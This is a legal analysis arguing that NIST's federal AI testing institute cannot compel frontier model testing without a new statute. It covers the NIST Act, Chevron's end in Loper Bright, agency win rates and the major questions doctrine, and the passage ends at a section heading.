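# Why a voluntary federal AI institute cannot become a regulator without a new statute

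## Does NIST's founding law let it give orders to companies?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the U.S. Commerce Department, houses a federal institute that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The department set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It tests models only with the consent of the companies that build them. Whether NIST could make that testing compulsory depends on what Congress has authorized it to do.

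A federal agency in the United States has only the powers that Congress gives it. Anything it orders, forbids or punishes must rest on a delegation, which is a grant of power written into a statute. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it, and that it "may not confer power upon itself."

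That case was about telephone accounting. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted state regulators to follow its schedule for writing off telephone equipment when they set prices for calls within their own states. This depreciation accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the revenue those prices had to raise. The FCC's side argued that slower write-offs would hold back the efficient national network that Congress had told the agency to develop. The justices accepted that Congress had set that goal but ruled against the agency because another section of the same law kept it out of intrastate service. They added that if the two sections had truly conflicted, they would have been disinclined to favor a general statement of purpose over a provision defining the agency's reach. The FCC was a regulator with wide powers, and it lost because of an express limit on them. For NIST, the first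 question is whether Congress gave it any power to regulate AI companies at all.

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how federal agencies act. Under section 558(b), in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an agency may not impose a sanction or issue a substantive rule or order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law." A substantive rule creates duties for people outside the agency, and the Act defines a sanction broadly enough to cover any compulsory or restrictive action. The agency must therefore be working on a subject that Congress assigned to it, and it also needs authority for the particular kind of act. That authority may be general or specific, and the drafters chose the word "law" over "statute" so that it could also come from a treaty or a court decision. NIST therefore needs some legal grant of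 power to impose requirements on private companies, but the grant doesn't have to mention frontier models.

### The words of the statute

Congress founded NIST in 1901, and its charter, amended many times since, is now section 272 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The first subsection establishes NIST as "a science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory." The second authorizes the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to "take all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter," and lists thirteen functions.

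That list describes the work of a laboratory that serves clients. NIST is to "assist" industry, "facilitate" the sharing of information about standards, "cooperate" with companies and governments in establishing "voluntary consensus standards," and "advise" on technical problems. One function, developing "methods for testing" equipment and systems, comes close to what the institute does with frontier models. But the authority to develop a testing method does not give NIST a right to receive the models it would test. Another function lets NIST enter into contracts and cooperative research agreements. This is the natural legal basis for the institute's work with AI companies, but it depends on the companies agreeing to take part.

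Section 272 then lists 32 activities that NIST may carry out in pursuit of those functions. Six of them, mostly about cybersecurity and privacy, contain the word "voluntary." The word "inspection" appears once, in an item that lets NIST cooperate with the states on their methods of inspecting weights and measures. NIST may "certify" measuring apparatus and reference materials. The last item is a catch-all, but it covers only "other activities similar to those specified." Section 272 does not give NIST the power to enter premises, issue subpoenas, levy fines or keep a product off the market.

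The AI provisions, added in January 2021, are even weaker. Every "shall" in section 278h–1 of the U.S. Code imposes a duty on NIST. It must "advance collaborative frameworks," "support the development" of technical standards, and work with others on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems." Its director may support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems and on ways of auditing them. Under a 2022 amendment, the director may also set up testbeds, including ones that examine the conditions under which an AI system fails or succumbs to an attack. This is the closest NIST's law comes to frontier model testing. Congress provided for the testbeds "in coordination with" other agencies, universities and the private sector, but it did not require developers to bring models to them, and it attached no penalties to the section. It authorized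 spending that rose from $64 million in 2021 to $93.7 million in 2025.

Section 278h–1 does not mention the institute either. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST without a statute of its own, so a House committee was still working in June 2026 on a bill to put it into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Consistent with the section, NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, which establishes "voluntary agreements" and helps industry develop "voluntary standards." Its new name follows a presidential order of September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and adds nothing to its powers. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands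 AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), advised clients that the order changes terminology and leaves existing statutes as they were.

The case for a NIST rule is stronger than the discussion so far suggests, because the NIST Act contains a rulemaking clause. Section 277 of the U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Commerce to make regulations on fees, on the tolerances for "standards submitted for verification," on the sealing of standards, on the handling of money, and on "such other matters as he may deem necessary for carrying this chapter into effect." A determined government lawyer could combine this clause with the phrase "all actions necessary and appropriate" to defend a rule. The lawyer could argue that NIST's tasks include working out how to test AI systems, that it cannot do this well without the most capable systems, and that the Secretary may therefore deem it necessary to compel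 developers to supply them, since some may refuse.

The clause's last words allow only regulations that carry the chapter into effect, and no part of the chapter obliges a private company to bring anything to NIST. The Secretary may judge which regulations are necessary for that purpose, but cannot use them to add duties the chapter doesn't contain. The listed subjects support this reading because they all concern running a laboratory: what it charges, how accurate a weight must be before the laboratory will seal it, and where the money goes. Those terms apply to a manufacturer only if it sends in a weight. Courts ordinarily interpret a trailing phrase like "such other matters" in light of the items before it, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, a judge would do so without deferring to the Secretary's interpretation.

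### Information given to NIST for its cybersecurity work

In one area, U.S. Code section 272 expressly forbids NIST to impose requirements, rather than just not giving it the power. In 2014 Congress asked NIST to support voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. Under subsection (e), NIST "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" particular solutions, products, or ways of designing them in this work. The subsection also bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information given to NIST for this purpose "to regulate the activity of any entity," though duties to report under other laws still apply. This lets a power company describe its weak spots to NIST's engineers without its regulator using that disclosure against it.

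The AI provisions repeat part of the first restriction by barring the risk management framework from requiring anyone to use specific technology products or services. They do not repeat the second, so Congress has not barred regulators from using the unreleased models or internal test results that a developer shares with the institute under section 278h–1. The developer could try to claim the cybersecurity protection for tests of a model's hacking ability, but that protection covers only information given for the purpose of the critical infrastructure standards, and it is doubtful how much frontier model testing would qualify. A confidentiality agreement helps, but it cannot bind a state regulator that has not signed it.

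These restrictions on what NIST can prescribe in cybersecurity do not imply that it may prescribe things elsewhere, because under *Louisiana* an agency needs a grant of power, and the absence of a ban is not a grant. Still, the restrictions are a weaker obstacle to compulsory testing than people sometimes suppose. An order to submit a model for evaluation does not require the developer to use particular products, and only a strained reading would treat it as dictating a design. If Congress had given NIST a general power to regulate AI, neither clause would obviously prevent such an order.

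### Powers that look like exceptions

People commonly call NIST a non-regulatory agency. The label is accurate for its AI work, but it does not quite fit some of the other work Congress has given it over the years.

The most familiar binding standards that NIST writes are the federal information processing standards, known as FIPS. Under section 11331 of the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, NIST develops security standards for federal computer systems and the Secretary of Commerce makes them "compulsory and binding." In 2006, NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 200* gave notice that the Secretary had approved binding minimum security requirements. According to NIST's *FIPS General Information*, agencies cannot waive a mandatory standard, while private organizations "may" adopt it. Elsewhere, NIST recommends the standards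 to private organizations as "valuable resources." The statute does cover some private firms, because its definition of a federal information system includes a system that a contractor operates for an agency. An AI company running a service for the Treasury could therefore be bound by a security standard that NIST wrote, but only for the system it operates as a government supplier. The statute would not cover the model it sells to everyone else.

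NIST's AI framework does not by itself bind even federal agencies. Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would have little purpose if the framework already did.

The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 gives NIST power to compel cooperation with its investigations of building failures. When a building failure kills many people, or comes close to doing so, NIST's director may send in a team of investigators. Under the current U.S. Code, the team may enter the site after showing its credentials and a written notice, inspect design and maintenance records, and test and remove pieces of the structure. The director may subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. If someone disobeys, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the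 court can punish continued defiance as contempt.

These are real powers over private parties, and they belong to NIST by name, but they are narrow, apparently by design. They begin only after a building fails, and they serve to find out why. At the end of the inquiry, the team publishes a report with recommendations, and the chapter of the U.S. Code titled *National Construction Safety Team* directs NIST to "promote" and "encourage" their adoption by others. Nothing in the chapter gives NIST authority "to require the adoption of building standards, codes, or practices." NIST can subpoena the blueprints of a collapsed tower, but it cannot tell the next builder how thick to make the fireproofing. The powers also don't carry over to other technologies. If a data center collapsed, a team could take the beams, but the Act would give it no general authority to evaluate the AI models that had been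 running inside.

Congress has let NIST write enforceable rules in at least one case. A little-known provision, section 240 of Title 15 (headed *Rules and regulations* in the U.S. Code), has NIST's director make rules "for the enforcement of sections 237 to 242," with reasonable tolerances and subject to the Secretary's approval. Congress named the official who would make the rules and the sections they would enforce, and it limited the rules to what those sections provide.

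The last exception concerns refrigerators, and it also shows how voluntary technical work becomes law. In the 1950s small children were suffocating in iceboxes and refrigerators because the doors would not open from inside. In 1955 a House subcommittee asked the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, to work with manufacturers on performance criteria for a safety release. The bureau's *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior*, dated October 1956, describes the work. The bureau and the manufacturers' association agreed on most of the criteria but not on how hard a trapped child could be expected to push. So the bureau had some 60 children between two and five push on the door of a box disguised as a red "Santa Claus chimney," and a significant share of them could not push with more than ten pounds of force. Manufacturers found it hard to design a latch that would open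 with so light a push. A second study, with 201 children in a darkened playhouse, followed in the summer of 1956, and the manufacturers paid for most of it.

None of this bound manufacturers. The legal force came from the Refrigerator Safety Act, which President Eisenhower signed on August 2, 1956. The act made it unlawful to ship a household refrigerator across state lines unless it had a device, conforming to a federal standard, that allowed the door to be opened from the inside. Violators faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Congress required the first standard to be published within a year and gave manufacturers another year and 90 days to comply. It made the Secretary of Commerce, rather than the bureau, responsible for prescribing the standard, and a 1972 law moved that job from the department to the new Consumer Product Safety Commission.

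Each of these powers came from an express statute in which Congress specified who held the power and what it covered. In the refrigerator case, the bureau could measure how hard a child pushes before anyone had legal authority over latches, but it took a body with lawmaking power to turn that measurement into an obligation. State legislatures are now doing the same with NIST's AI framework. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Rafal Fryc's piece for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes them pointing developers and deployers toward the framework and building it into legal requirements. Where a company must then follow the framework, the duty comes from the state's statute, and if the legislature repealed that statute, following the framework would be voluntary again.

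### A hypothetical rule, taken piece by piece

Suppose NIST nevertheless issued a rule for any developer that used more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, to train a model. The developer would have to submit the model for testing 30 days before release and await the result. Some parts of this hypothetical rule would be lawful.

The rule's subject matter is probably within NIST's authority. Congress has assigned NIST research into the safety, robustness and auditing of AI systems and authorized testbeds for finding out how they fail, so a plan to test frontier models fits squarely within its work. The threshold is not a legal problem by itself either. NIST may decide which models most deserve study, and a count of training operations is as good a measurement as many others it uses. If the Secretary of Commerce signed the rule under section 277, the government could also cite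 that section's rulemaking clause.

NIST cannot require developers to submit their models without a delegation of power to do so, and neither section 272 nor section 278h–1 contains one. The government would cite the phrase "all actions necessary and appropriate" and argue that voluntary testing leaves out developers who decline. That may well be true, but the Court rejected much the same argument in *Louisiana*, where it refused to let an agency act merely because the action would "best effectuate a federal policy." The comparison is imperfect because the statute in that case expressly denied the agency jurisdiction. But the Court stated the need for a grant of power as a rule for agencies in general, and section 558(b) has no exception for agencies with good reasons to act without one.

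The waiting period would require even more legal authority than the duty to hand over a model, because it bans a company from selling the model until testing ends. The ban might last only a month, but the rule as written would keep it in place if NIST's testers ran late. When Congress wanted to keep unsafe refrigerators off the market, it wrote "It shall be unlawful" and attached a criminal penalty. Even the construction safety teams, which have subpoena power, cannot stop anyone from putting up a building.

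If a developer ignored the rule and released its model on schedule, NIST could not fine it, because NIST's statute provides for no fine and section 558(b) bars the agency from creating one. The 2002 Act lets the Attorney General go to court over a subpoena in a building inquiry, but NIST's AI provisions contain nothing similar. The developer could also sue before any attempt at enforcement, asking a court to set the rule aside as beyond NIST's authority, and on this text it should win.

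Without the parts that fail, all that remains is an announcement that NIST would like to test models above a certain size about a month before release, and an offer to sign agreements with willing developers. The institute already has roughly this arrangement. The Secretary of Commerce has much stronger powers under other statutes, especially those on export control, but the validity of an order under one of those statutes would depend on that statute, and issuing it in NIST's name would not strengthen it.

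### Whether NIST would lose by gaining power

Congress could change all this, but some people who value NIST's work oppose doing so. They worry that if outside testers could fine a company or delay its launch, its lawyers would let them see only what the law required. Testing an unreleased model exposes a company's trade secrets and failures, which its engineers can discuss more openly with engineers at an agency that can't punish it.

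The institute's recent record gives this some support. According to Cybersecurity Dive, NIST said the institute's 2026 agreements with AI companies would help the two sides exchange information and spur "voluntary product improvements," and that officials from across the government could test models, including in classified settings. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not carry out national security tests alone and needed "close collaboration" with governments. NIST's written guidance also has willing users. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House hearing that it contains many recommendations "that we actually follow," News From The States reported. NIST, Crampton and Shah are all either parties to the arrangement or content with it, and their statements don't show how much companies would hold back under a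 different one.

Perhaps better evidence is that Congress has twice legislated on the same theory. It barred regulators from using what companies tell NIST about cyber risks. Earlier, in the construction safety law, it barred NIST from disclosing volunteered safety information that has no direct bearing on the failure under investigation, if disclosure would discourage others from volunteering the same kind. But the same law lets NIST's director issue subpoenas. Congress evidently thought that one agency could compel some evidence and still be trusted with what people volunteered, provided the statute protected it.

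Companies decide for themselves what to volunteer, which counts against the trust argument. A developer with an unremarkable model loses little by letting the institute examine it, but one with a worrying result and a competitor a few weeks behind has good reason to delay, and that is the model the government would most want to see. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the institute also does its own testing, but outsiders are poorly placed to judge how much difference that testing makes. The administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*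 (2026).

An agency without regulatory power can still come under political pressure. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, said the White House had one of its offices receive informal reports from the institute's officials, which raised concerns about the officials' independence. NIST's own history, *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*, describes a worse episode in the early 1950s, the "trauma" of an affair over a battery additive. The agency had no power to ban the additive, yet its director lost his job during the affair and later got it back.

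One way to address both worries is the refrigerator arrangement, in which NIST measures and another body decides what the law requires. This division is sensible, but it would preserve less of companies' present candor than it seems to. If the institute's findings go straight to an agency that can block a release, developers will treat the institute as the first stage of that agency's review, whatever the statute calls it. To keep companies sharing information, Congress would have to specify which findings the regulator may use, as it did for cyber risks in 2014.

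## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024. Under that practice, which began in 1984, judges often had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. If NIST issued the hypothetical rule today, a judge would decide what its statute means without deferring to the government. Even with Chevron deference, NIST would probably have lost in court and been unable to compel testing.

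### The two steps, and the one before them

The doctrine takes its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, states had to require permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Act did not make clear whether a source was a single machine or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat the whole plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

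The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and gave judges two steps to follow in such cases. A judge first used the ordinary methods of interpretation to see whether Congress had answered the precise question in dispute. If it had, that answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on that question, the second step was to uphold the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

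The Court later justified Chevron deference by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute an agency will carry out, it wants the agency to resolve it. That presumption is plausible only if Congress gave the agency some power to make law. The Court turned this condition into a test in *United States v. Mead Corporation* (2001). The Customs Service had let Mead's day planners into the country duty-free for several years, but in 1993 its headquarters sent a letter reclassifying them as bound diaries, which carried a 4 percent tariff. The government asked the courts to defer to the letter.

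The Court refused, by eight votes to one, to give the Customs ruling Chevron deference. An agency could claim that deference only if Congress had given it the power to make rules with the force of law and it had used that power to adopt its interpretation of the statute. Lawyers came to call this test "step zero." Customs had 46 offices issuing some 10,000 rulings a year, none of them binding on third parties, and the justices did not believe Congress meant all of these to have the force of law. An agency that failed the test could still ask for a weaker form of deference, named after *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which a judge gives the agency's view as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency deserve.

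### Who pays for the monitor on a herring boat

The case that ended Chevron deference concerned another part of the Commerce Department, the National Marine Fisheries Service. Under the main federal fisheries statute, the Service may require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data on the catch. The statute requires foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programs, and vessels in the North Pacific to pay for their observers. It caps the fees for the last two groups at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the fish. It does not specify who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats.

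For a time the government paid for the monitors. In 2020, the Service issued a rule that aimed to put monitors on half of all herring trips and required owners to hire a monitor when the government did not supply one. The Service estimated that a monitor would cost up to $710 a day and could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Several family fishing businesses sued, arguing that Congress had listed the boats that must pay and theirs were not on the list. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found the statute not "wholly unambiguous" and, over one judge's dissent, deferred to the Service. The appeals court in Boston also ruled for the government in a companion case, *Relentless*.

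The Supreme Court overruled Chevron on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It took up only the question of deference and left open who should pay for observers on fishing boats. The vote was six to two in *Loper Bright*, where Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did not take part, and six to three in the companion case. Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." In his account, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and judges must find that meaning. He reasoned that ambiguity does not prove Congress wanted an agency to choose, since it may be an accident of drafting. He thought deference least appropriate where the ambiguity concerns the extent of the agency's own power.

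Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that some statutory questions have no single best answer for a judge to find. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates proteins, so someone must decide whether a particular chain of amino acids is long or regular enough to be one. Kagan thought Congress would rather leave that decision to the FDA's scientists, who work for a president whom voters can remove, than to judges, who lack scientific training and don't answer to voters. Roberts replied that courts routinely decide technical cases, and that the parties and the agency can explain the science to them.

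AI law would raise many questions about what a statute's words cover. If a statute covered every "new" frontier model, for example, someone would have to decide whether a retrained copy of an old one counts. The majority treats this as a question of law and gives it to the judge unless Congress assigned it to someone else. Kagan sees it as a choice that Congress left open, and she would have accepted any reasonable answer from the agency.

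### The powers that agencies keep

Congress can still assign such choices, and a court must respect the assignment. *Loper Bright* describes three ways of doing it:

- Congress may tell an agency to define a term. One nuclear safety law requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard," and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation.
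- It may let the agency "fill up the details" of a program that the statute sets out in outline.
- It may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable," as when it directed the EPA to regulate power plants if the agency found this "appropriate and necessary."

In each case the judge decides where the agency's discretion ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. Courts still defer to agencies on facts and policy, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires it. They can also still give an agency's reading of a statute *Skidmore* respect, which carries most weight when the reading depends on facts within the agency's expertise, or dates from the statute's enactment and has not changed since. The Court left its old Chevron holdings in place, so the EPA's bubble is still lawful. That protects agencies with long regulatory histories more than it would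 protect an agency new to regulating AI.

The herring case shows that an agency rule can survive the end of Chevron deference. After the Supreme Court sent the companion case back, Judge William E. Smith upheld the same rule without any deference in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025). He reasoned that regulated businesses normally bear the cost of obeying regulations, and that Congress would not have authorized penalties for unpaid observer fees unless it expected boat owners to pay them. He relied most on a clause that lets a fishery plan "prescribe such other measures, requirements, or conditions and restrictions" as are "necessary and appropriate" for conservation. Smith concluded that this clause gave the agency broad discretion, which covered the rule.

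The fishermen's lawyers announced an appeal in September 2025 in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *After Ending Chevron Deference, NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Illegal Fishery Monitoring Rule* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the fishermen in January 2026, when its *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) still listed the case as pending. The government may drop the rule before the courts decide the case. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposes the rule, reports in *Update from Loper Bright* that the fisheries agency has suggested the Secretary of Commerce could rescind the monitoring requirement directly.

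### The hypothetical rule under the old law and the new

Smith's ruling is the most helpful decision since 2024 for a lawyer representing NIST, because NIST's charter also authorizes actions that are "necessary and appropriate." The lawyer would argue that if this phrase allows an agency to make a fisherman pay $710 a day for a monitor, it also allows NIST to make an AI company submit a model for testing.

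The phrase "necessary and appropriate" extends a different power in each statute. In the fisheries statute, it extends the government's power to prescribe requirements for fishing boats. That statute lets plans limit gear and catches, provides for compulsory observers, and sets penalties. In NIST's charter, the same words extend the power to run a laboratory. They may well cover buying more computers or recruiting more testers, but they do not authorize NIST to regulate the laboratory's clients.

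If the Secretary had issued the rule in 2023, after public comment, and cited the general rulemaking clause in NIST's statute, the government would have had some arguments at step zero for applying *Chevron*. It would have used a formal procedure, unlike the customs officials in *Mead*. It could have pointed out that many regulatory statutes contain similar general clauses, which often leave open whether the regulations may bind outsiders. It could also have cited *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), in which the Supreme Court deferred to an agency even on the scope of the agency's own power.

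Even under Chevron, a judge would have needed some sign that Congress expected NIST to make binding rules for private companies. The subjects the clause lists are fees, weights and the handling of money, so only a generous judge would have upheld the rule.

At step one, the government would have argued that the statute's silence about compulsory testing left a gap for NIST to fill. The herring statute had such a gap, because Congress had authorized compulsory observers without saying who would pay for them on herring boats, but one of the three appeals judges in Washington still thought the silence meant that the Service had no power to make the boats' owners pay. NIST's statute does not mention compulsion itself, and it describes the agency's AI work as voluntary and collaborative. A judge using the ordinary methods of interpretation would probably have found that the statute clearly gave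 NIST no power to compel testing, and would not have gone on to step two. The ban on releasing a model before testing ends would have been even harder to defend as a permissible reading of a power to develop "methods for testing."

The argument is shorter under current law, because the judge looks for the best reading of the statute and finds no power to compel. A court would respect NIST's expertise on how to test a model, but that expertise has little bearing on whether Congress made testing compulsory, and NIST's long practice of calling the work voluntary would count against it. The rulemaking clause does not help much either. In Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, a panelist, Judkins, said that a general rulemaking grant does not trigger deference unless it also gives the agency some discretion.

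The 2024 decision therefore removed a slim chance that a court would defer to NIST if it claimed regulatory power under its existing statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) points out that Congress could restore some form of deference by statute. Courts would then be more receptive to NIST's reading of the law, but NIST would still lack the power to regulate.

### Agencies that already regulate

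The decision matters far more to an agency that has power over companies and wants to apply it to something new. The FCC is the clearest example. Its strongest powers apply to a "telecommunications service," which carries a user's information without changing it, and not to an "information service," which offers a capability for retrieving or using information. To impose net neutrality rules, which stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing websites, the FCC needed broadband to be a telecommunications service. It classified broadband that way in 2015, reclassified it as an information service in 2018 and reversed itself again in 2024. Under Chevron, the appeals court in Washington had upheld both the 2015 and 2018 classifications.

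In January 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The court held that broadband is an information service, regardless of the FCC's current view, because it offers customers the capability to reach and use other people's content. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) that the panel in effect applied the *Skidmore* factors without citing the case, and counted the FCC's inconsistency against the agency.

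The Supreme Court upheld an FCC classification of cable broadband in 2005, but the Sixth Circuit did not consider itself bound by that decision because it concerned a different order. The Congressional Research Service concluded more broadly that an old order upheld under Chevron may be safe, but a new order based on the same legal theory is not. The Sixth Circuit's ruling still stands, as the court refused a rehearing in March 2025 and public interest groups decided that August not to go to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re MCP No. 185*.

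The FDA lost a similar dispute about three months after the FCC. In 2024 it had issued a rule treating laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, as medical devices. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal district court in Texas threw out the whole rule, citing *Loper Bright* (Ropes & Gray, *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule*, 2025). He reasoned that the tests are professional services that laboratories perform with physical tools, whereas the FDA's power covers devices (Pearson and Wilson, *Not Medical Devices*, 2025).

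An agency that tried to regulate general-purpose AI models under an older statute would face the same kind of argument. If the FDA claimed authority over a chatbot because people ask it about their symptoms, the company would answer that it sells a general service, and a judge would decide which description fits the statute better. The FDA could use its medical knowledge to explain the risks, but it could no longer win just by showing that its reading of the statute was reasonable.

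Sometimes the loss of deference changes the result. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) describes a restaurant industry challenge to a Labor Department rule. The trial court applied Chevron and ruled for the department, but the appeals court applied *Loper Bright* and vacated the rule. Courts have so far upheld the herring rule both with and without deference.

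Agencies can also win at the Supreme Court. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld, by seven votes to two, a federal rule on kits for assembling guns at home. The Gun Control Act of 1968 regulates any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and the Court found that at least some kits meet that description before they are assembled. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a longtime critic of Chevron, wrote the opinion. The government did not need deference because the 1968 law's wording covered a product that became common decades later.

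That ruling is encouraging for regulators facing new technology, but only within limits. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the government only had to show that it was valid for some kits. The government could also rely on a statute that plainly regulates the sale of weapons, while NIST has no comparable power over the sale of AI models.

### How often agencies now win

The fullest count, *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. It comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. Goodwin and Holm counted a case as an agency win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court rejected the rule for another reason.

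| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron-era holding settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a 2017 study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, covered 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71 percent of them, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when they applied Chevron than when they did not.

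The drop from 71 to 57 percent is probably real, but it is only a rough measure of the decision's effect. The two studies cover different courts and select their cases differently. Agencies and companies also change their behavior. A cautious agency may stop issuing its boldest rules, which raises its win rate, while companies may bring challenges they would once have thought hopeless. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published appellate and Supreme Court cases, warns of many such problems with drawing simple conclusions from win rates.

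The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats agencies' lower win rate as a sign that judges are doing their job again. The Justice Department, which defends agencies in court, stresses how often they still win. One of its attorneys said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026).

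*Skidmore* respect seems to make little difference. Goodwin and Holm found that judges considered the *Skidmore* factors in 15 of the 49 cases in which the court looked for the best reading of an ambiguous term. Agencies won eight of those 15, about the same share as in all 49. They did much better where the court found that Congress had given them discretion. Some of that gap must reflect stronger cases, since a court that finds a grant of discretion has already accepted much of the agency's argument.

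### A vague AI statute

The end of Chevron deference matters for any law Congress might pass to make testing compulsory. Suppose Congress ordered developers to submit "advanced" AI models to NIST for testing before release, without defining "advanced". Under Chevron, NIST could have set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, and a court would have upheld that choice if it was reasonable. When smaller models became as capable as the old large ones, NIST could have lowered the threshold.

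Now a developer just above the line could ask a judge to decide what "advanced" means. NIST would argue that the word is flexible, like "appropriate," and leaves the choice to the agency. The outcome would be hard to predict. Goodwin and Holm found several terms that courts could arguably have treated as grants of discretion and did not. In *Moctezuma-Reyes*, an immigration case that the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights discusses, the court likewise found no grant of discretion and decided for itself what the language meant. If a judge settled on a fixed meaning for "advanced," NIST could not revise it as the technology changed, and Congress would have to amend the law.

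This would give companies some stability. Broadband providers went through three reversals in nine years under the same statute, and AI developers might prefer a fixed definition to one that changes with each administration. But a fixed definition could become outdated in a field where the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. Congress can avoid much of this problem by expressly letting the agency define the term by regulation, as it did for nuclear safety hazards. A court could still ask, under the major questions doctrine, whether Congress had authorized so large a power clearly enough.

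## Would compulsory AI testing count as a major question?

A rule that kept a frontier model off the market until the government had tested it would probably count as a major question, but a rule that only required developers to report what they were building probably would not.

The major questions doctrine applies when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance that the statute does not plainly grant. The government then needs "clear congressional authorization," and it can lose even if a court applying *Loper Bright* would ordinarily have accepted its reading of the statute.

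NIST would probably lose on an ordinary reading of its statutes, before a court reached the major questions doctrine. The doctrine matters more to agencies that already regulate, and to any loosely worded AI law that Congress might pass.

### How a court applies the doctrine

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, a strong supporter of the doctrine, set out its steps in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. In his version a judge asks three questions:

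1. Does the general wording of the statute cover the claimed power on an ordinary reading? If it does not, the government loses and the doctrine never comes into play.
2. Is the power of major economic and political significance?
3. If it is, did Congress clearly authorize it?

Congress can satisfy the third question without naming the power. Kavanaugh drew four considerations from earlier cases. They weigh against an agency if it has found a new power in an old statute, has long read the statute more narrowly, claims a power outside its expertise, or relies on a minor or cryptic provision. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett have used the same four.

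The order of the steps in the major questions doctrine is not settled. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), the Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. The Court first considered whether the case was major, and concluded that it was partly because the agency's claim was new and rested on an obscure provision. Novelty can therefore hurt an agency twice, by making the question look major and the authorization look unclear.

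### The tobacco case and the law that followed

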